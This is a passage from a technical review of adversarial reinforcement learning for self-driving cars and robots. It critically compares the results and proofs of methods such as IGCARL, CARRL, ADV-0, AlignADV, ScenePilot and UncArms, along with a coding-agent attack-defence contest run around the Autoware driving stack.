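| SAC_Lag | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

The paper's main claim is that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9%. This is the relative gain over DARRL at the largest limit, where IGCARL succeeded 87.2% of the time and DARRL 68.2%, a difference of 19 percentage points. At the smallest limit, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL, SAC and SAC_Lag. Without an attack, IGCARL averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% slower than the fastest method.

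Both IGCARL and DARRL did better at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. Any attack allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so unless Fan and colleagues trained a separate driver for each limit, the attacker at 0.05 must have missed more damaging attacks that were available to it. The freer attackers in Liang and colleagues' experiments did the same. Fan and colleagues do not say whether each finished driver faced a new attacker trained against it. Only IGCARL had trained against this kind of planned attack, which probably favours it.

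These results do not show whether a general-sum reward is better than a zero-sum one, because DARRL's adversary already aims for collisions and no driver in the comparison trained against a zero-sum adversary. IGCARL's lead could come from the adversary's planning, the constraints or both.

Two further tests measured how much false readings changed the car's acceleration, not how often it crashed. Under random noise of up to 0.05, IGCARL's output never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. The other test altered the readings in a single step, in the direction that most affected the output. IGCARL was again very stable, and so was TD3, one of the ordinary methods. But TD3 completed only 5% of turns under the planned attack at the largest limit, so small changes in output are poor evidence that a driver is safe.

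Fan and colleagues also changed the amount of traffic. They list the chance of a new vehicle appearing each second as 0.03 and 0.07, probably a misprint for 0.3 and 0.7, since training used 0.5. In these tests, IGCARL's success rate was about 10% higher than DARRL's at the largest limit, a smaller lead than in the training traffic.

### CARRL: five attacks per trial

It is a strong assumption that an attacker falsifies every reading, and training against one may teach the driver to disregard its sensors all the time. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, therefore allows the adversary at most five attacks in a trial of up to 30 steps. It keeps the left turn in SUMO and both reward functions. The method is called CARRL, for criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning.

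The adversary now must decide both when to attack and which acceleration to aim for. It sees the true readings, its remaining budget and the action the driver is about to take. The part of its network that picks the acceleration learns only from steps when the adversary attacked, because the pick has no effect on other steps.

At most a sixth of the steps in a full-length trial can be attacked, so the driver encounters few attacks while driving. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps in separate memories and takes half of every training batch from each. It also limits how far the driver's action probabilities may differ between true and false readings, but only on attacked steps.

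Wei and colleagues ran 500 trials for each training run. These are the percentages of completed turns, and again almost every failure was a collision:

| Driver | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.03$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| SAC_Lag | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| FNI | 100 | 43.7 | 23.3 | 12.7 |
| DARRL | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
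| CARRL | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 |

CARRL's lead was smallest at the largest limit, where it collided in 38.7% of trials and SAC_Lag in 61.3%. The paper's abstract gives this difference of 22.66 percentage points as "22.66%". CARRL also kept its lead in lighter and denser traffic than it was trained in. In light traffic, its turn completion rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. In dense traffic, it still completed more than half of its turns at the largest limit.

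CARRL was also the slowest method when there was no attack, averaging 10.98 m/s while every other method averaged at least 12.62 m/s. Wei and colleagues consider this caution justified in a dangerous manoeuvre. But some of CARRL's safety may come from driving more slowly, and comparing it with an ordinary driver held to the same speed would show how much.

In another test, the attacker had no limit on the number of attacks and disturbed the car at every step. CARRL was compared with a variant trained against an adversary that also had no limit. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than the variant's, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower, so its car must have ended more trials without either crashing or arriving. When the attacker had only five attacks, or none, CARRL did clearly better than the variant. This is good evidence for limiting the number of attacks during training, because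 the variant differed from CARRL only in its adversary. Both adversaries were rewarded only for crashes, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of zero-sum rewards.

The comparison did not include IGCARL, and the two papers' results differ too much to compare the methods indirectly. With no attack, DARRL completed 98.5% of turns in one paper and 81.7% in the other. At a limit of 0.05, it did better against an attack at every step in the IGCARL experiments (68.2%) than against only five attacks in the CARRL experiments (42.2%).

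### Should the adversary want what the driver fears?

Under IGCARL's reward function, a zero-sum adversary, which minimises the driver's return, could do better by keeping the car stationary than by making it crash. A car at 13 m/s earns about 0.87 points per step. Fan and colleagues describe a test in which the other drivers crashed around steps 15 to 20. A car that crashes at step 15 has earned about 13 points and loses 1 for the collision, so it finishes with about 12. A car that stands still for all 30 steps earns nothing.

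Experiments by Liu and colleagues, which counted safety violations separately from reward, show that the most dangerous attack can raise the driver's reward. In one task, a simulated car earned points for driving fast between two boundaries, and committed a violation if it crossed them or exceeded a speed limit. False sensor readings chosen to maximise violations raised the violation score from 0.16 to 184 per trial. They also raised the reward from 561 to 625, because the car went faster. An adversary that earned points for lowering the reward would have avoided this attack. In a second task, which required the car to circle inside a safe region, the same kind of attack raised the violation score from 1.3 to 39 and lowered the reward from 447 to 248, so causing violations does not always conflict with lowering the reward.

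A designer can answer this objection and keep the game zero-sum by setting a large enough penalty for crashes. In the example above, a penalty of 20 points instead of 1 would leave the crashed car with −7, so the adversary would score higher by causing the crash. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) took this approach in the racing simulator TORCS. The driver earned small rewards for progress and lost 2.5 points for damage or getting stuck. After every ten steps by the driver, the adversary took full control of the car for one step. In the full method, the driver also kept ten separate estimates of each action's value and avoided actions whose estimates differed widely, while the adversary sought those actions out.

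The table gives the best average crash penalty per trial, with values closer to zero being better:

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Zero-sum adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random actions, driver avoids uncertain actions | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Zero-sum adversary, with the uncertainty terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

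A zero-sum adversary can thus teach a driver to avoid crashes, at least when the reward penalises them heavily. Pan and colleagues also ran into one of the problems from the lane-change study. When the adversary joined at the start, the driver never earned any reward, so they first let the driver practise alone for 550,000 steps. A heavy crash penalty also changes what the driver aims for when nobody attacks, and can make it overcautious. With separate rewards, a designer can train the adversary solely to cause crashes without changing the driver's reward.

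When the driver and the adversary have separate rewards, the driver loses the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the opponent in the two-route game earns 10 for catching the robot on the short route but 20 for catching it on the long one. At equilibrium, the robot takes the short route two-thirds of the time, because the opponent then earns the same from either camera position. The opponent still watches the short route 60% of the time, and the robot's average cost is still 10. But an attacker who wanted only to raise that cost would always watch the short route, raising the average to 11.33. In the zero-sum game, no attacker with one camera could raise it above 10. A general-sum equilibrium protects the robot only against an opponent that behaves like the one in the game. Such a game can also have several equilibria that differ in how well the driver does, whereas all equilibria of a zero-sum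 game give the driver the same return.

Some general-sum games keep part of the guarantee. If the adversary's total bonus $C$ in the semi-competitive game depended only on its own pushes, subtracting $C$ from the driver's reward would leave the driver's incentives unchanged and make the game zero-sum, as in the robber games of Horčík and colleagues. If that zero-sum game has value $v'$ and the original game without a bonus has value $v$, the driver's equilibrium strategy earns at least $v' + C$ against any adversary, and $v'$ is lower than $v$ by at most the largest possible bonus. But that bonus is 6 points per step and the driver never earns more than 3.5, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The assumption about $C$ also holds only roughly, because the bonuses stop when the car leaves the road.

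Liu and colleagues kept a worst-case guarantee only for safety. Their driver maximises its reward while keeping its expected safety violations below a threshold, and it trains against an attacker that maximises those violations. If expected violations stay below the threshold against the worst such attacker, no other attacker with the same limit on false readings can push them above it. IGCARL and CARRL offer no such guarantee because neither requires the collision rate under attack to stay below a threshold.

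On the straight road, this training cut the violation score under the worst attack from 184 to almost zero, and lowered the car's reward without an attack by about 10%. In the circling task, it lowered the reward by about 40%. The trained driver's violation score in that task was only 1.4 under the attacker meant to maximise violations, but 9.0 under another attacker, which maximised the driver's reward. The first attacker had evidently not found the worst attack, and the guarantee holds only if it finds it.

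## What happens when the adversary steers the surrounding traffic?

Another car can cause a crash without touching the ego vehicle's controls or sensors, for example by cutting in too closely. To train against such behaviour, researchers usually start from real traffic, so that the other cars still drive in a way somebody might meet on a road. A common source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. *Closed-loop adversarial training* turns these recordings into a training ground:

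1. Load a recorded scene into a simulator, with its map and the first moments of everyone's motion.
2. Let a traffic model, a neural network trained on ordinary driving, propose several paths that one nearby car might take next.
3. Pick a path that endangers the ego vehicle, given how its current policy tends to drive.
4. Run the scene with that path and use the result to improve the policy.
5. Repeat with other scenes. As the policy changes, so do the paths that endanger it.

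The best-known version is CAT, which Linrui Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It scores each path the adversary could take by how plausible the path is, where the ego vehicle will probably be, and whether the two vehicles would collide. CAT's traffic model never changes, so the adversary can only choose among the paths that a model of ordinary driving generates.

### ADV-0: a zero-sum game over traffic

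*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which changes the loop so that the adversary gains whatever the driver loses, including points for progress and comfort, and the traffic model also learns during training. This makes training a zero-sum Markov game between the driver's policy and the traffic model.

An adversary with no other limits could simply ram the ego vehicle. ADV-0 therefore penalises the traffic model for moving away from its original version. If $G_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the original model gives to path $Y$ in scene $X$, and $J(\pi, Y)$ is the driver's return against that path, the ideal adversary chooses paths with probability

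$$G^*(Y \mid X) \propto G_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)\, \exp\!\left(-J(\pi, Y)/\tau\right).$$

Suppose the original model gives a 90% chance to an ordinary path, on which the driver earns 5, and a 10% chance to a sharp cut-in, on which the driver earns 3. The adversary then cuts in 45% of the time at a temperature $\tau$ of 1 and 86% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. This is the error-prone adversary of Reddi and colleagues, except that rare manoeuvres start with a lower probability.

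Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because that would mean summing over every possible path. ADV-0 gets round this with direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues developed in 2023 for language models. The program needs to know only which of two paths is worse for the driver:

1. The current traffic model proposes a set of paths for a scene.
2. The program estimates the driver's return against each one. It compares the path with the driver's most recent trips through the same scene and checks for overlaps and lost progress, without running the simulator again.
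3. It forms pairs of clearly different paths. In each pair, $Y_w$ is the path with the lower estimated return and $Y_l$ the other.
4. It adjusts the traffic model $G$ to reduce the loss below.

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w \mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w \mid X)} - \log\frac{G(Y_l \mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l \mid X)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the more harmful path becomes more likely relative to the original model. ADV-0 then holds the traffic model fixed and trains the driver, again favouring harmful paths when it samples from that model. Like RARL, it alternates between training the two players.

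### What the convergence proof covers

The paper proves that an idealised version of ADV-0 converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. The proof repeatedly updates an estimate $V(s)$ of the driver's value in each state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left\{ -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(s,a,Y)}{\tau}\right)\right]\right\}, \qquad Q(s,a,Y) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

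The expression in braces is a soft version of a minimum. It approaches the driver's worst outcome over all possible paths at very low temperatures and the average outcome at very high ones. Each update multiplies the difference between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference at least halves every 69 updates.

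The appendix sets out how the program departs from this ideal:

| | Proof | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's choice | Exact optimum over all possible paths | A limited sample of paths from a network that learns gradually |
| Harm done by a path | Exact return | Estimate based on the driver's recent trips |
| Driver's training | Exact improvement at every round | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
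| Driver's objective | Includes the term for unlikely traffic | Driving reward only |

The estimates of harm are reasonably good. In a test with 12,800 simulated trips, they ranked pairs of paths correctly 80% of the time. The driver earned 29.9 on average against the paths that the estimates selected and 27.6 against the worst paths in the same samples, so the adversary did less damage than it could have.

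The proof also doesn't match the program. Its formula lets the adversary choose again in every state and respond separately to each action the driver might take, whereas the program's adversary chooses one path for the whole scene before the driver acts. In the two-route game, the first adversary would see the robot's route before pointing the camera, and the second would not. The appendix cites a minimax theorem to justify changing the order of moves, but that theorem applies to a driver who randomises against one shared distribution of paths. The equilibrium in the proof therefore appears to belong to a more pessimistic game than the one ADV-0 implements.

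The equilibrium also depends on the temperature, which ADV-0 does not lower to zero. An ADV-0 driver at equilibrium could still be exploited by an attacker who ignores how people normally drive, much like the robot that faced an error-prone opponent in the two-route game.

A second theorem links training to real roads. It puts a lower limit on the driver's real-world return, equal to its return under attack minus

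$$\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_{\text{ref}})\right]}.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained traffic model has moved from the original, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the subtracted amount is about $2.4V_{\max}$ at a divergence of only 0.0003. Returns range at most from $-V_{\max}$ to $V_{\max}$, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the original traffic model accurately represents real traffic, an assumption that is hardest to defend for the rare events ADV-0 is meant to prepare for.

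### Results with six learning algorithms

The researchers trained drivers in MetaDrive, a fast driving simulator, on Waymo scenes. They used six reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO, PPO, SAC, TD3, and versions of PPO and SAC with safety constraints) and five random seeds for each. Every driver then faced recorded traffic and four kinds of attack, including SAGE, another generator of dangerous traffic, and a hand-designed attack. The table gives the percentage of scenes that ended in a crash, averaged over the six algorithms:

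| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attack | CAT attack | SAGE attack | Hand-designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Hand-designed attack | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0, fixed traffic model | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| ADV-0, full method | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

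ADV-0's drivers crashed least in every test, including the three attacks they had not trained against. They also did better in recorded traffic, so preparing for attacks did not worsen their ordinary driving. They completed 71% of their routes on average across the five tests, compared with 68% for CAT and 64% for training on recorded traffic alone. The full method took 5.9 hours for about a million training steps and CAT took 4.0, so part of the gain required more computing.

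Some individual results run against the averages. With TD3, for example, drivers trained with the full method crashed in 18.7% of recorded scenes, compared with 16.0% for CAT. All these drivers are still poor, since even the best average in the table is a crash in roughly one of every six recorded scenes.

The column for ADV-0's attack is a weaker test than its name suggests, because its rewards match those listed elsewhere in the paper for an adversary with an untrained traffic model. Against the trained version, the average reward fell from 44.6 to 43.5 for drivers trained with the full method and from 41.0 to 39.0 for drivers trained against a fixed traffic model. Training thus made the attack stronger, and drivers that had trained against a learning adversary lost less reward to it. These figures measure performance against particular attackers, but measuring exploitability would require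 training a new traffic model against each frozen driver.

Most of the attack's strength came from favouring harmful paths among those the traffic model proposed. Against a driver trained by reinforcement learning, the original model caused crashes in 12.5% of scenes when it sampled paths by plausibility alone and in 36.3% when it favoured harmful ones. Training the model raised the crash rate to 40.7%. The hand-designed attack caused crashes in 69.6% of scenes in the same comparison, which suggests that ADV-0 causes far fewer crashes than it could because it favours plausible traffic.

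Researchers disagree about whether an adversary should aim only for crashes. Fan and colleagues objected that a zero-sum adversary may make the ride slow instead of dangerous. ADV-0's adversary does sometimes make the ego vehicle stall at a junction or leave its route, but the ADV-0 paper counts this as an advantage because such failures matter too. When the researchers rewarded the adversary only for collisions and kept the rest of the method, the resulting drivers crashed in 27.0% of scenes, up from 24.0% with the original reward. This difference is only slightly larger than the typical spread between training runs, but the experiment isolates the effect of the reward better than comparisons between whole methods do.

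A temperature of 0.1 worked best. At values near zero, the adversary always chose the most harmful path and probably overwhelmed the driver early in training. At 5, it chose so randomly that training resembled domain randomisation.

### Rare events from real recordings

The researchers also searched the Waymo recordings for dangerous moments that had happened without any adversary. They selected scenes in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding, crossed the same spot less than a second apart, braked or jerked hard, or followed unusual paths. The drivers had not trained on these scenes. In one version of the test, the other cars reacted to the ego vehicle, and in the other they followed their recorded paths:

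| Training | Shortest time to collision, others react | Shortest time to collision, others replay | Near misses, others react | Near misses, others replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 0.59 s | 0.98 s | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| CAT | 0.83 s | 1.42 s | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| Hand-designed attack | 0.86 s | 1.60 s | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| ADV-0, full method | 0.99 s | 1.53 s | 63.5% | 61.0% |

ADV-0's drivers had the fewest near misses and drove more smoothly. When the other cars replayed their paths, however, drivers trained on the hand-designed attack kept a slightly longer time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course. A near miss is a dangerously close pass without a collision, so a driver could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more. The comparison would be more convincing with crash rates for the same scenes. It still shows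 that training on invented attacks can carry over to naturally occurring dangers, at least within one dataset and one simulator.

ADV-0 can also improve driving software that wasn't trained by reinforcement learning. Further training with it reduced the crash rate of PlanTF, a planner that learned by imitating recorded drivers, from 35.7% of scenes to 26.3%. The crash rate of a second planner, SMART, fell from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both planners became more cautious about speed.

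### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Plausible traffic can still make the task unsolvable. A car in the next lane may swerve as real drivers occasionally do, yet leave the ego vehicle no time or room to escape. The driving agent learns nothing useful from such a scene, just as it learned nothing from walled-off goals in the maze experiments, and it may start to drive timidly everywhere.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, address this with a method called AlignADV. Its traffic model learns from pairs of paths too, but a path's value now depends on whether a competent driver could survive it:

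1. For each recorded scene, the traffic model proposes 32 paths for another car.
2. A rule-based expert drives the ego vehicle against each path. The expert perceives everything perfectly and knows in advance where the other vehicles will go.
3. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.
4. Direct preference optimisation makes solvable paths likelier and unsolvable ones less likely. If the expert fails on every path in a scene, the program prefers those on which it got further.

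This cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 (about 4% of the total) to 20 (0.13%). The remaining paths were about as varied and as dangerous as before, with the average shortest time to collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds.

Even a 4% share of unsolvable scenes matters, because adversarial training samples scenes more often when the driver is likely to fail. AlignADV draws its training scenes with a weight of $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the driver's predicted chance of success. If the driver succeeds 80% of the time on solvable scenes and never on unsolvable ones, a 4% share of unsolvable scenes becomes 17% of the draws, while a 0.13% share becomes less than 1%.

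Rutherford and colleagues had the same problem when they chose robot-navigation maps by failure rate. Their measure of learnability automatically avoids hopeless maps. Mei and colleagues instead use "learnability" to mean that a scene is solvable but still difficult, so their method depends on the expert's judgments being correct.

Those verdicts can be wrong in both directions. The expert's rules may fail in a scene that a better driver could survive. A driver who sees only the present may also be unable to find an escape that requires knowing the future, much as the agent in the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues could only guess.

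AlignADV predicts a driver's success without simulating every scene. It presents the driver with 149 standard situations and records the steering and acceleration it chooses in each, which Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. A second network combines this fingerprint with the driver's intended actions at key moments of a scene and estimates of how good those actions are. In a separate check on 146 policies, the fingerprint alone predicted a driver's average success rate to within about 2 percentage points. The program updates its predictions every 25,000 steps. The chance of creating a new attack rises from zero at the start of training to 90% halfway through, which gives the driver time to learn the basics.

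Mei and colleagues trained drivers with TD3 in MetaDrive, using 382 Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing. They compared AlignADV with CAT, recorded traffic and simpler ways of choosing scenes. AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps, and its drivers crashed less and completed more of their routes in both normal and adversarial traffic. The method does not seek an equilibrium. It trains its traffic model before the driver and then keeps that model fixed, although it still selects paths to suit the current driver.

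### Searching for avoidable failures

One way to decide whether a crash was avoidable is to compare with an expert driver. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the laws of motion instead. It looks for situations that a vehicle could physically escape but in which the driving software under test still fails.

Their calculation starts from braking distances. If two cars approach each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ and can brake at rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, together they need

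$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

to stop. At 15 and 10 metres per second, with braking of 8 m/s² each, this comes to 20.3 metres. If the gap is only 15 metres, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, but steering might. The cars have 0.6 seconds before they meet at their current speeds, enough to move 0.9 metres sideways relative to each other at 5 m/s². ScenePilot combines braking and steering into a feasibility score for each moment, and a negative score means that no manoeuvre would help.

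A second score estimates the risk of a crash with this particular driver. A small network learns this score from collisions during the search. Reinforcement learning then trains the surrounding cars to maximise total risk while keeping total feasibility above a threshold $\varepsilon$. Varying $\varepsilon$ produces situations nearer to or further from the physical limit.

With a threshold on the total alone, many harmless moments could offset one impossible one. ScenePilot therefore also checks each step and steers the other cars back towards feasible situations when they get too close to the limit. Just before any crash, the collision is unavoidable, even if the driver caused it by braking late, so interpreting the score requires checking whether an escape existed earlier. The formula also assumes instant reactions and full braking, so no real driver could avoid some of the crashes it classes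 as avoidable.

ScenePilot keeps the ego vehicle's policy fixed throughout the search, as in the fresh-attacker tests of Gleave and colleagues, but adds a limit to exclude hopeless situations. On SafeBench, a set of simulated tests for driving software, Ruan and colleagues report that the collision rate rose by 6.2 percentage points while hopeless situations stayed rare. Further training on the situations they found reduced later crashes. This was only one round of attack and repair, and the results with PATROL and retrained runners suggest that a repaired policy needs a new search before anyone calls it robust.

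### Self-play without a dedicated attacker

Traffic can also become challenging when every car is learning to drive. In self-play, one network controls all the cars in a scene, and each car tries to reach its own destination. GIGAFLOW does this on a very large scale (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). According to *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt et al., 2026), GIGAFLOW also gives cars different reward weights, such as the penalty for collisions, so that some drive more aggressively than others.

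This method does not by itself lead to an equilibrium, because cars with separate destinations are playing a general-sum game. The traffic is varied but not worst-case, because no car is rewarded for making another one fail.

Marvi and colleagues add some pressure of that kind with UncArms, a method in which half of the cars in each training episode are "probing" cars. These earn a bonus for increasing the uncertainty in their three nearest neighbours' decisions. The program measures uncertainty by running a car's network five times with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs disagree. The bonus depends on the change in disagreement from one step to the next, so a car gains nothing by following a neighbour whose uncertainty is already high. Probing starts after 750 million steps of ordinary driving practice and reaches full strength at 1 billion, out of 1.5 billion in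 total. After training, every car drives normally.

Disagreement was a good predictor of failure. Among the tenth of cases with the least disagreement, about 1% ended in a collision, a departure from the road or an unfinished trip, compared with 15% among the tenth with the most.

The tests compared UncArms with plain self-play on 10,000 Waymo scenes and then, without further training, on two other driving datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2. The score is the percentage of trips that reached the goal without a collision:

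| Test | Score, plain self-play | Score, UncArms | Collision rate, plain self-play | Collision rate, UncArms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

UncArms scored higher on all three datasets, with the largest gains on unfamiliar ones, but it collided slightly more often on two of them. If 99.12% of nuPlan trips reached the goal without a collision, at most 0.88% can have included one, yet the reported collision rate is 9.53%. The two figures must count different things, so the score alone is weak evidence of safer driving.

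Marvi and colleagues also tested a small imitation of GIGAFLOW, which used their own network with varied reward weights and trained for 1.5 billion steps, about nine hours on one graphics processor. It scored 94.70% on Waymo and 91.82% on nuPlan, below plain self-play. These scores are little evidence of how well the original performs, since it runs at a much larger scale.

UncArms is not designed to find an equilibrium either. Marvi and colleagues say the contest is not zero-sum, since the ordinary cars get no reward for resisting the probing ones. They did not test against a trained attacker. In the Waymo tests, all the cars drove normally under the same policy, and on the other two datasets the surrounding cars replayed recorded paths.

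## What has been tested on physical robots and complete driving software?

All the driving studies so far took place in simulators. Ma and colleagues copied a real vehicle's steering limit but did not drive the vehicle. There is much less evidence from outside simulators. One group took a policy trained against adversaries and ran it on a small wheeled robot among people. Another tested attack programs against defence programs using a complete set of driving software, but the car was simulated.

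### A wheeled robot among people

*Collision-free Navigation of Human-centered Robots via Markov Games* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2020) models a robot in a busy shop as one player in a Markov game and the people around it as adversaries. The robot trained in a flat, two-dimensional simulator with three adversaries at a time. The adversaries knew where everyone was. The robot had only a laser scanner with a range of 3.5 metres, its own speed, and the distance and direction of its goal. Ye and colleagues used three kinds of adversary:

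- Chasers earned points for getting closer to the robot and 15 more for hitting it.
- Blockers earned the same, but lost points whenever the robot got closer to its goal.
- Crossers had the chasers' rewards, but the robot's goal lay behind them, so it had to get past.

The robot earned points for progress toward its goal, earned 15 points for arriving, and lost 15 for a collision. The game is general-sum because a chaser loses nothing when the robot gets closer to its goal. Even an exact equilibrium would therefore lack the worst-case guarantee it would have in a zero-sum game, and Ye and colleagues do not claim to have found an exact equilibrium.

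The adversaries became more dangerous as training went on. A single difficulty setting raised their top speed from 0 to 1.5 metres per second, widened them from 10 to 40 centimetres and made their knowledge of positions more accurate. The robot's top speed was 1 metre per second, so a chaser could outrun it at the hardest setting. Raising the difficulty in two large jumps caused sharp temporary drops in the robot's reward, but the reward ended at about the same level as with two smoother schedules. Training took about 2,000 episodes, or four hours.

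In simulated tests against these adversaries, Ye and colleagues report a higher success rate for their robot than for three existing methods. But their robot had trained with these same adversaries, and the robots using the other methods had not. The most informative comparison is with DRLMACA, whose learning algorithm Ye and colleagues reused almost unchanged. DRLMACA's robots train among copies of themselves, and they made very long detours when an adversary approached. Training with adversaries evidently helped, though perhaps only against opponents of the same kind. Training a new attacker against the robot's frozen policy would have tested whether the benefit extends further.

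Ye and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a TurtleBot3, a small research robot with a cheap laser scanner. It drove among pedestrians walking at random, and then several people tried to block it from different directions. They report that it moved smoothly and found a way past two people who were deliberately obstructing it. The trial shows that such a policy can run on real hardware, but they do not report the number of trials, the success rate, or how another method did on the same robot. The people in its way were also improvising, so the trial did not test the policy against an attacker trained to find the movements it handles worst.

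### A four-legged robot that stayed in simulation

Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025), in *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used the method of Reddi and colleagues, in which the adversary makes fewer mistakes as training goes on. They applied it to a model of the Unitree GO1, a commercial four-legged walking robot, in the physics simulator MuJoCo, but did not test a physical GO1.

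The robot's navigation policy chooses how fast it walks forwards and sideways and how fast it turns, and a separate walking policy turns those commands into positions for 12 joints. The adversary is a single moving obstacle that controls only its own sideways speed and earns reward for getting close to the robot. The paper presents this as a zero-sum game, but the robot's reward also depends on reaching the target and facing the right way, so the two rewards do not appear to sum exactly to zero.

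The test room contained an adversarial obstacle trained beforehand and two fixed obstacles in random positions, which the robot had not met in training. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues trained each method from ten random seeds:

| Training | Score in the test room |
|---|---|
| One fixed obstacle, randomly placed | 0.0 |
| One obstacle moving at random | 0.0 |
| RARL | 0.13 |
| Adversary that gradually makes fewer mistakes | 0.39 |

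The paper prints a percent sign after these scores, but they are more likely to be fractions, which would mean success in 39% of trials for the new method and 13% for RARL. The text doesn't make clear which is correct. Either way, the new method scored three times as high as RARL, but it failed in most trials even if the scores are fractions. The two scores of zero are odd, because a robot trained around a randomly moving obstacle should sometimes succeed. Either the test was very hard or those two baselines had barely learned to navigate, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adversaries. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot can handle only one obstacle at a time.

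### Programs that attack and defend a full driving stack

A real self-driving car runs on a *stack* rather than a single neural network. A stack is a collection of programs that detect objects, plan a path, control the pedals and steering, and stop the car if something fails. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware, a widely used open-source stack, in the detailed driving simulator CARLA, with attackers and a defender operating around it.

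The players in this contest are programs written by coding agents, which are language models that write and revise software. Five attackers each had a speciality, such as perception, planning or control, and a single defender had to cope with all five. The contest ran for eight generations:

1. Each coding agent had 40 minutes to write or revise its program. It could study the opposing programs from the previous generation and the results of those matches.
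2. The researchers' system checked the programs and froze them.
3. The defender's program faced each attacker's program in a separate drive along a clear 60-metre route with no other traffic.
4. The results and the tested programs went back to the agents for the next generation.

Only the attack and defence programs changed between generations. Autoware's software and the language models' weights stayed the same, and the language models took no part in the drives. The attackers started with access to the messages that Autoware's components send one another, so the study does not show how hard that access would be to get.

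Of the 40 matches, 18 ended at the goal, 16 ran out of time and 6 ended in a collision. The defender first tried to repair false messages, and in the second generation all five drives timed out. It then added a recovery driver, a program that could take direct control of the car, and in the third generation all five drives reached the goal. In the fourth, one attacker exploited the rule for when the recovery driver should stand down, and the car crashed. Later attackers focused on the recovery driver.

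These results do not show how much the defence helped. Before the contest, the researchers confirmed that Autoware could complete the route undisturbed, but they ran no drives with only an attack or only a defence. The attack may have been harmless anyway when a car reached the goal, and the defender's own program may have been at fault when a car timed out. The researchers also ran each pair of programs only once, so luck could have decided any match.

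The other half of the study included the missing controls, and its results show why they matter. There, the programs fought over a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk 3 metres:

| Condition | Walks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 8 of 8 |
| Defence only | 8 of 8 |
| Attack only | 10 of 40 |
| Attack and defence | 25 of 120 |

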